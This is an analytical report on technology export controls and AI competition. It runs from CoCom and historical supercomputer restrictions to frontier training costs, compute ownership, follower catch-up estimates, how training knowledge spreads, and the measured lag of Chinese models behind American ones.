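CoCom's members wanted to restrict military technology and leave ordinary trade alone, but the same technology often had both military and civilian uses. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks built at a factory with Western equipment, and American politicians then demanded wider controls. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The Biden administration also promised to control only a "small yard" of technologies, then expanded it in 2023 and 2024. A former official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought every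 day to keep it small. Lind and Mastanduno argue that a longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to ignore it.

The best-known case of evasion that Lind and Mastanduno describe is from the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, sold computer-controlled milling machines to a Soviet shipyard. The shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union got much of what it wanted but that its economy failed to make good use of it.

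The worst quarrel among the allies began in 1981, when the United States imposed sanctions over martial law in Poland and applied them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

Lind and Mastanduno think China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Its companies compete in world markets and have repeatedly absorbed foreign technology. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals that other countries need. The Netherlands and Germany do not feel threatened by China as they did by the Soviet army. Without a standing committee like CoCom to coordinate controls, the United States has announced them before its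 allies have, and Chinese companies have used the time to stockpile.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The authors cite the fall in the American share of the satellite market, which Hoffner has shown to be a poor measure of the harm done by controls. The Pentagon's estimate, which they also cite, implies that the Soviet Union used Western technology to close about six years of the microelectronics gap, so it must have absorbed some of that technology quite well. They argue both that China is getting the banned chips and that scarcity is pushing its companies to innovate. Each may be partly true, but any chips that get through reduce the scarcity.

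Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" and that it strengthened an early American lead in computing. The Soviet Union never had a computer company that could compete abroad, and it had very little access to American engineers. Two who did move there, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, made some of its rare breakthroughs possible. China, by contrast, has hired specialists from the world's leading chip companies.

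Galeev and Sastry offer no measure of success, though, and by the end they call CoCom's results mixed. They differ little from Lind and Mastanduno on the facts and disagree mainly about what to do now. Galeev and Sastry want closer cooperation among allies and a registry to track each chip after its sale. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join.

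Both articles judge CoCom mainly by whether banned goods got through, but how many got through also matters. A few smuggled IBM computers were enough for engineers to study the design, but they did not give the Soviet Union a computer industry. A country that wants to train AI on smuggled chips needs thousands of them, and has to keep smuggling more.

### India and the Cray

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors. The United States worried that India might use it to design nuclear weapons, and in 1987 approved only a single-processor version, for forecasting the monsoon. In November that year India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build its own supercomputer.

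The centre delivered its first PARAM 8000, with 64 processors, in August 1991. A prototype had come second to an American machine at a show in Zurich the year before, but the ranking covered only the computers that ran there. A version with 256 processors could in theory do a billion calculations a second, but in practice it reached 100 to 200 million. That was close to the top speed of one processor in the Cray X-MP, a design from the early 1980s. Programs written for a Cray also had to be rewritten to divide the work among the PARAM's processors.

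India built PARAM in under four years, while its cryogenic rocket engine took nearly twenty. The main reason is probably that India could buy the parts that were hardest to make. PARAM's processors were transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed to work together in large numbers. India learned to connect and program the chips but not to make them, so a control that also covered transputers would have been much harder to get around.

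### China and the Intel processors

China's Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named three supercomputing centres and the military university that had built Tianhe-2, because the US government believed they were using supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. The rule provided for case-by-case review of licence applications, but the United States then refused to let Intel supply the processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2.

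In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It reached 93 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) describes the TaihuLight's 40,960 processors as designed and built entirely in China.

The refusal probably delayed one Chinese supercomputer and sped up later ones. It held up Tianhe-2, which might otherwise have reached about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight. Tianhe-2's owners eventually fitted Chinese processors instead, and it reached 61 petaflops in 2018. The refusal also led China to put more effort into such processors, but it was not why TaihuLight used them. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, points out that TaihuLight was already going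 to use Chinese processors. Its designers had built a smaller machine with an earlier version in 2011. The military university, meanwhile, found ways to get Intel chips for other supercomputers.

The TOP500 ranks computers by Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations and mostly measures raw calculating speed. Another test, HPCG, depends more on how quickly a computer can fetch data from memory, as many scientific programs do. The results published by HPCG (2016) put TaihuLight only third, behind a Japanese machine with about a ninth of its Linpack speed:

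| Computer | Linpack, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as share of theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (China) | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
| K computer (Japan) | 10.5 | 0.55 | 4.9% |
| TaihuLight (China) | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.3% |

insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) blames TaihuLight's small memory and the connections between its processors. Even so, it was useful for some real research. Three scientific simulations that ran on it were finalists for a leading supercomputing prize, and two of them sustained 30 to 40 petaflops.

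### From one machine to an industry

In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added three Chinese centres to the Entity List: the one that housed TaihuLight, the one that had designed its chips, and a supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. China stopped submitting its largest new machines to the TOP500 for several years. In June 2026 the Shenzhen centre's LineShine entered the list at number one, with 2,198 petaflops. It also came first on the HPCG benchmark, so its designers seem to have fixed TaihuLight's main weakness. TOP500 (2026) still ranked it first in November.

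LineShine is much less impressive as an AI computer. It came fourth on a test that, like AI training, uses less precise numbers, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Its core count implies about 45,000 processors, and Lockwood lists each at 240 trillion calculations a second in a number format common in AI training. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 990 trillion for roughly the same electrical power. On paper, LineShine equals about 11,000 H100s. Colossus, which the American company xAI built for AI training, opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) notes that most large cloud companies don't enter their AI computers in the ranking.

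Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* describes the processors as domestically designed, but the centre has not disclosed who manufactures them. In any case, a government can supply one national machine from a factory that produces mostly faulty chips, because it needs only about 45,000 good ones and can ignore the price. It can also pay engineers to adapt a few important programs to them. But AI companies need hundreds of thousands or millions of new chips every year, at a price their revenue can cover, and those chips must run software that changes constantly.

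The Soviet Union never managed this step with Ryad. Its officials had predicted 35,000 machines by 1980, but *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, an online history, puts the total at a little over 15,000 in thirty years. China has managed it in other industries and now supplies about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and lithium-ion batteries. But its solar industry could draw on Australian expertise and Californian investment as it grew. Huawei and China's other AI chip designers, by contrast, depend on factories that cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

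## How much computing and money does frontier AI training need?

South Korea's Nuri rocket cost about $1.6 billion to develop, and a government that could afford it could probably afford one large AI training run. But a company that wants to stay at the frontier now spends tens of billions of dollars a year, so the many people who expect training costs to keep frontier AI out of reach for a country like South Korea are partly right. How much this matters depends on whether the country needs today's best capability or can wait a year or two for it.

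### The price of one training run

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in 2025), took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations in a run by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent for a chip. An H100 can in theory do about 990 trillion operations a second, but during training it often has to wait for data. If it averages 30 per cent of that speed, Grok 4 would have needed about 470 million chip-hours, or 100,000 H100s for six and a half months. At $2 an hour,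 that would cost about $940 million. Denain and Wu allow for averages between 15 and 35 per cent and rents between $1.50 and $3, which would put the cost of such a run between $600 million and $2.8 billion.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a lower figure for the most expensive run, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates count electricity and wear on the hardware instead of cloud rent, so they leave out the cloud company's profit.

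It is less clear how fast the cost is rising. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that it had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures, because the performance bought by each dollar spent on chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year, and together the two rates imply that computing grows roughly fivefold a year. But Poleg shows only a tenfold rise in cost since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. One reason may be that companies found ways to improve models without larger runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Companies have also become more secretive, so the largest recent runs may be missing from the data.

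### The rest of the bill

The final run produces the released model. Before it, a developer pays for smaller-scale experiments, computer-generated training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Two of the three, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

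| Company | Research computing over about a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

In theory, a follower should need fewer experiments because it can see what has worked for the leader. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. A comparison of only three companies is weak evidence of how much a follower can save.

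The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale shows that the company, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this and free users at most $640 million, so at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. OpenAI devoted a larger share of its computing to serving users in 2025, about half, with the rest going to research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

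Staff and data add to the cost. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, with $7.33 billion spent on computing and the other $5.3 billion on staff, marketing and everything else. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, which now includes practice environments where models learn by trial and error.

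These budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion for the year. A frontier model falls behind within months, and keeping up means paying for a larger one, whereas a rocket like Nuri can stay in service for years after its builders have paid for it. A government could save money by not offering its model to the public, but it would also give up the revenue. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times what it spent on computing for paying customers.

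### Who has the chips and the money?

Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. These estimates, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, rely largely on customs records, which may miss some smuggled chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

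OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from these and other companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. That was 10 to 15 per cent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI was probably using about as much computing capacity as all of China had. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total. A well-funded newcomer therefore has a large market to rent from, if the chips' owners and governments allow it.

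Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculated in June that spending by the five largest owners was on course to exceed the cash from their ordinary business during the third quarter of 2026, so they would need to borrow more or draw on savings. A typical data centre that uses one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip.

Chinese AI companies have much less revenue to fund this kind of spending. Six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August. Anthropic's was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. If the ratio still holds, the six Chinese companies together earn less than $10 billion a year from AI, about what Anthropic now spends on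 computing in three months.

AI companies can spend more than their present revenue because investors will lend against future revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. China's largest technology companies also have profits from other businesses, and its government could spend heavily if it chose to. China would probably find it harder to get enough good chips than to raise the money. Lack of capital is more of a limit for middle-sized countries, few of which could spend $50 billion a year on one company's computing.

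### What would it cost China to match the largest American data centre?

Huawei has a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, that uses its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which draws on satellite images and company statements, estimates that the data centre has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings, power supply and cooling.

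Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Matching it would cost about $90 billion at Horinger's cost per H100-equivalent, and would take about 2.4 gigawatts of power. Another Epoch AI estimate puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in which case Horinger has about 5 per cent of its capacity and matching it would cost nearly $120 billion.

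Colossus 2 must have cost far less. The largest data centres now use close to a gigawatt, so if Colossus 2 cost about the typical $38 billion, each H100-equivalent cost between $25,000 and $33,000. Much of the difference comes from the age of the chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compares how many calculations a second each chip provides per dollar. Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's H100, both from 2022, were about equal. By 2024, Nvidia's B200 provided almost three times as many per dollar as the H100, while Huawei's 910C provided about a third more than the 910B.

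Newer chips therefore make computing much cheaper for anyone who can buy them. If Chinese buyers saw the same yearly gain as the world market, the $90 billion would fall to about $60 billion after one year and $40 billion after two. But the plans for Horinger suggest that the cost of computing there will rise. The building after next, due in early 2028, should use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips and add 37,000 H100-equivalents for $5.1 billion, or about $138,000 each. The higher cost may partly reflect the unit of measurement, which counts only calculations. Memory makes up nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, and a chip with more or faster memory can perform better in practice without counting as more H100-equivalents.

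The capacity of the largest data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so at that pace, a country that started to build a copy of Colossus 2 today would finish when the record was about ten times higher. Growth may slow, since Meta's Hyperion, the largest site now planned, should have only about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 in January 2028.

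A country can train a very large model without having the largest data centre. At 30 per cent of its rated speed, Horinger could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about eight months. It would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less reliable than Nvidia's and the training runs Huawei had disclosed as of July 2025 used only several thousand chips. The run would also leave no capacity for experiments, which use most of the research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied.

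### How long would a follower take to catch up?

Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a country can catch up with an earlier frontier without ever matching the leader's spending. Suppose that methods improve g-fold a year and reach everyone at once, and that a follower has a fraction f of the computing the leader has today. After t years the follower's computing is worth f × gᵗ times the leader's present amount. It reaches the leader's present level when this equals 1, which takes

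t = ln(1/f) / ln(g) years.

If methods improve threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing must wait about 2.1 years to match the leader's current results. Halving the follower's computing adds ln(2)/ln(g) years to the wait, where g is the factor by which methods improve each year. When g is 3, a chip control that took away half of a rival's computing would therefore delay it by less than eight months, rather than doubling its wait.

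The value of g is very uncertain. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates it at only about 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4 or 5 from the capabilities of released models, but leaves out distilled models, which learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 for all stages of training.

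The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the smallest amount of computing used to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025, the rate that matters most to a follower. Different ways of averaging give 16-fold or 60-fold a year, well above the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues had found for 2012 to 2023. The paper's overall expectation for the following year was about 20-fold.

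| Value of g | Where it comes from | Wait with a tenth of the leader's computing | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4–5 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.4–1.7 years | 2.9–3.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20 | MIRI | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The higher values seem closer to what a follower experiences, because it can use better data and distillation as well as better algorithms. But they come from few models, and developers may have tuned some of those to do well on the tests. Epoch AI's own 80 per cent range is 2 to 50, so a follower with a tenth of the computing could wait anywhere from seven months to more than three years.

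The formula also assumes that the follower's computing stays fixed. If the follower instead keeps a tenth of the leader's computing while the leader's grows fivefold a year, the follower's grows fivefold too, and ln(g) becomes ln(5g). With g at 10, the wait falls to about seven months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a similar gap in October 2026, when the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. The match is partly luck, since Z.ai's research budget in the table above was only about 4 per cent of OpenAI's, and other capabilities may have different gaps.

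Progress can also come in jumps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it on some tests with its R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess. With g at 3, the formula would have predicted a two-year wait. Training models to reason was a new and very productive method, and DeepSeek got most of its benefit almost at once.

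### Do better methods help everyone equally?

An earlier study estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important changes from that period by removing them from small models. Together, these changes explained less than a tenfold gain. The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

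Some changes in training methods help more when the model is larger. In one study's extrapolation, two such changes account for most of the progress the study could explain, which would mean that the companies with the most computing gained the most. But the extrapolation runs to 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸. Even if it is right, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing already trains models large enough to get most of the benefit, so the finding matters more for universities and small companies.

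Epoch AI considers whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. It sees no reason to expect smaller laboratories to invent faster, since testing ideas takes computing too. Leaders can also copy followers, and even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. Distillation helps followers most and might reduce the computing they need several-fold. If it saved two-thirds, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would be in the same position as one with three-tenths, and with g at 3 its wait would fall from 2.1 years to 1.1. Epoch AI concludes that these methods together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap, but presents this as a judgement from limited evidence.

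### Why the frontier can stay closed while older capability spreads

The catch-up formula gives the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, but the leader will have advanced by then. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper chips and better methods. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to train each year, so more builders can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability each year, which also helps the builder with the largest budget.

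If the two kinds of improvement together make training ten times cheaper every year, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in a year and $10 million in two. After two years, a company still spending $1 billion would reach a level that costs $100 billion today. Smaller builders would therefore get capabilities the leader used to have, but the leader would stay as far ahead as before.

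The access effect has been large. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. If chips have improved at Epoch AI's rate since then, training a model as capable in late 2026 would cost about $5 million with g at 1.6 and about $500,000 with g at 3. These figures exclude experiments and staff, but many universities could afford the training run itself. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using a model with a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has also fallen, by a factor of between five and ten a year.

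A leader can extend its advantage by increasing its spending faster than others do. OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and by the formula, a follower whose capacity grew more slowly would have fallen further behind. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, or design chips that are cheaper for them than for anyone else. But a leader that releases an open-weight model spares everyone else the cost of training one as good.

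Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves accuracy very little. A government that wants a model to translate documents or sort tax records may find last year's models good enough. An old model would serve it less well in direct competition, where even a small lead can matter a lot. In cybersecurity, for example, leaders could use their newest models to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. If followers stay six to seven months behind, defenders have about that long to make the repairs.

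## How does knowledge of how to train frontier models spread?

Better training methods spread at different speeds and by several routes, although the catch-up formula assumes that they reach everyone at once. Companies publish papers, release models and hire one another's staff, and some train their models on the outputs of rivals' models. A few people have stolen documents. A country that downloads a finished model can use it the same day but learns much less about how to train the next one.

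### What papers and open-weight models pass on

Much of the basic method is public. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017 in enough detail for any competent laboratory to build one, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it was trained on. Such papers usually leave out the training data, much of the code and the failed experiments, so readers have to repeat part of the work.

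Users of an open-weight model can run it immediately and can see from the weights how it is built. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). But Moonshot has not disclosed what it trained K3 on. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) therefore uses a figure of 35 trillion tokens from another company's model to estimate K3's training compute.

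Anyone with a model's weights can also train it further. In 2026 DeepSeek did this with its own V4-Flash, keeping the size and design of the April version but adding more post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. According to DeepSeek, the new version did much better than a preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. An outsider could in principle make similar gains and skip pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But the outsider would still depend on somebody else to pre-train the next generation.

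### DeepSeek's papers and staff

DeepSeek has published more than most of its rivals. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model described how it had reduced the memory and computation needed for training, partly by using less precise numbers. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to the report, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek noted that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories about a six-million-dollar model omitted that caveat.

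In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek explained how to train a model to reason, which OpenAI had kept secret when it released o1. The model attempts each mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked. It released the weights but not the training data or the full training code.

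A group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect within days, in a small model that learned an arithmetic game for about $30 of computing. Matching DeepSeek's scores took about two months. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that their first attempt at the published method scored 30 on a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47 for a model of the same size. They reached 50 after making several changes, then published their code and data. These times are for groups that already had a good open-weight model to start from.

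Most of DeepSeek's researchers were trained in China. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people named on its papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year. Stricter American visa rules would therefore have done little to stop DeepSeek, though its researchers had certainly read American papers.

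### Distillation

DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how much a model can learn from the outputs of a stronger one. A medium-sized model that DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error scored 47 on the mathematics competition. The same model scored about 73 when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Training on these examples took far less computing than training R1, but it depended on R1 already existing.

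Companies are allowed to distil their own models and, if the licence permits it, open-weight ones. The dispute is about closed models, whose owners forbid customers to use the outputs to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than the number of examples DeepSeek had used to train its own smaller models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

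Distillation probably explains part of Kimi K3's performance. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judges that Moonshot distilled K3 partly from Claude, but that this was far from the only reason for its performance, since K3 was also the largest open-weight model yet. Distillation passes on much of what the stronger model can do, but not how its developer trained it. A company that relied on distillation alone would therefore depend on its rival's next release to keep improving.

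### People, purchased data and theft

Researchers who change employers take their experience with them, including skills that papers leave out. They can't take their old employer's computing power, and methods developed on a very large budget may not suit a smaller one. In the United States, researchers can move freely between companies because California does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

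Researchers move from the United States to China less often. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as US ones and have less computing power for experiments. But the number of researchers who return is a poor measure of their influence, because a few hold very senior jobs. They include Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who previously worked at OpenAI.

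Chinese companies can also buy some of this knowledge. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports, partly from industry rumour, that American data companies are selling training material to Chinese laboratories, possibly including the same practice environments that American laboratories use. Specialists decide what a model should practise and how to mark its attempts, so a buyer gets some of their judgement along with the material.

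Stolen weights give a thief a working model, but it loses value as newer models come out. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta had begun to share them with approved researchers, and hobbyists were soon modifying the model. Stolen documents are more useful than weights for building the next model, but only to people who can understand them. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its large clusters while he was setting up a company in China. Nobody has shown publicly that the theft led to a competitive model.

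### How many months behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

The newest estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, is that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Other recent estimates come from Epoch AI and two government testing bodies, CAISI (2026) in the United States and UK AISI.

| Models compared | Period | Lag | Source |
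|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed, on cybersecurity tasks | mid-2026 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed, on cybersecurity tasks | mid-2026 | 5 months | UK AISI |
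| Chinese and American | December 2026 | about 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and nearly all the leading American ones are closed, so comparing Chinese models with American ones measures much the same thing as comparing open models with closed ones.

To compute a lag, researchers combine many tests into one score for each model, then find the date when the leader had the follower's present score. This date is uncertain because scores jump with each release. Suppose the leader released a model that scored 146 in January and one that scored 150 in June, and the follower reaches 148 in October. The follower is nine months behind counting from the January model and four months behind counting from the June one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's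 releases and measure the distance between the lines.

Epoch AI measures the lag from the last day on which the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese one, treating scores within one point as equal. In the example, this gives the shorter lag of four months. Epoch AI uses an even looser test to compare open-weight and closed models, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that it is actually better than the closed one. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher raises the average lag from four months to six.

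CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results, with the probability of a correct answer equal to

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI scores models on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. A model has an even chance of answering a question whose difficulty equals its capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 12 times as high. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

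DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains the difference. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models for public tests, and Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI is an American government body, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so its longer estimate of the lag seems closer to the truth.

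The lag also depends on what the leading companies are working on. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o was released. SemiAnalysis points out that American companies had spent much of that period making models cheaper rather than more capable, and o1 had already begun to open a new gap.

A similar jump may have happened this autumn. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 was only three points behind Claude Opus 5 on the same index when Z.ai released it. But Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests in ways that lowered Chinese scores. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware mentions is a projection of how far Chinese models might fall behind with less distillation, and nobody has measured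 it yet.

### Why the true gap is larger

These figures compare only models that outsiders can test, and companies often have stronger ones. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3 on Epoch AI's index. That put China at least eight months behind counting from the release, or about a year counting from the announcement, although the released version differed from the one OpenAI first showed.

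The lag between the best models in existence equals the lag between the best public models, plus the leader's private lead (how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones), minus the follower's private lead. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but they probably hold back less because they have less computing power to serve a large model privately and rely on releases to win users. The private lead matters most when a company uses its strongest model to help develop the next one.

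### Attempts to hold the knowledge back

The leading American laboratories now publish much less about how they train models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers by six months, which is about as long as the lag. Chinese companies sometimes hold back as well. Z.ai, for example, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability.

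Companies have also made distillation harder by looking for suspicious accounts and hiding most of a model's reasoning, which is the most useful part for a student model to copy. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026 and that hidden reasoning is now a problem for DeepSeek. Hiding the reasoning also makes the model's answers harder for honest customers to check. A company that sells answers can't completely prevent buyers from using them to train other models.

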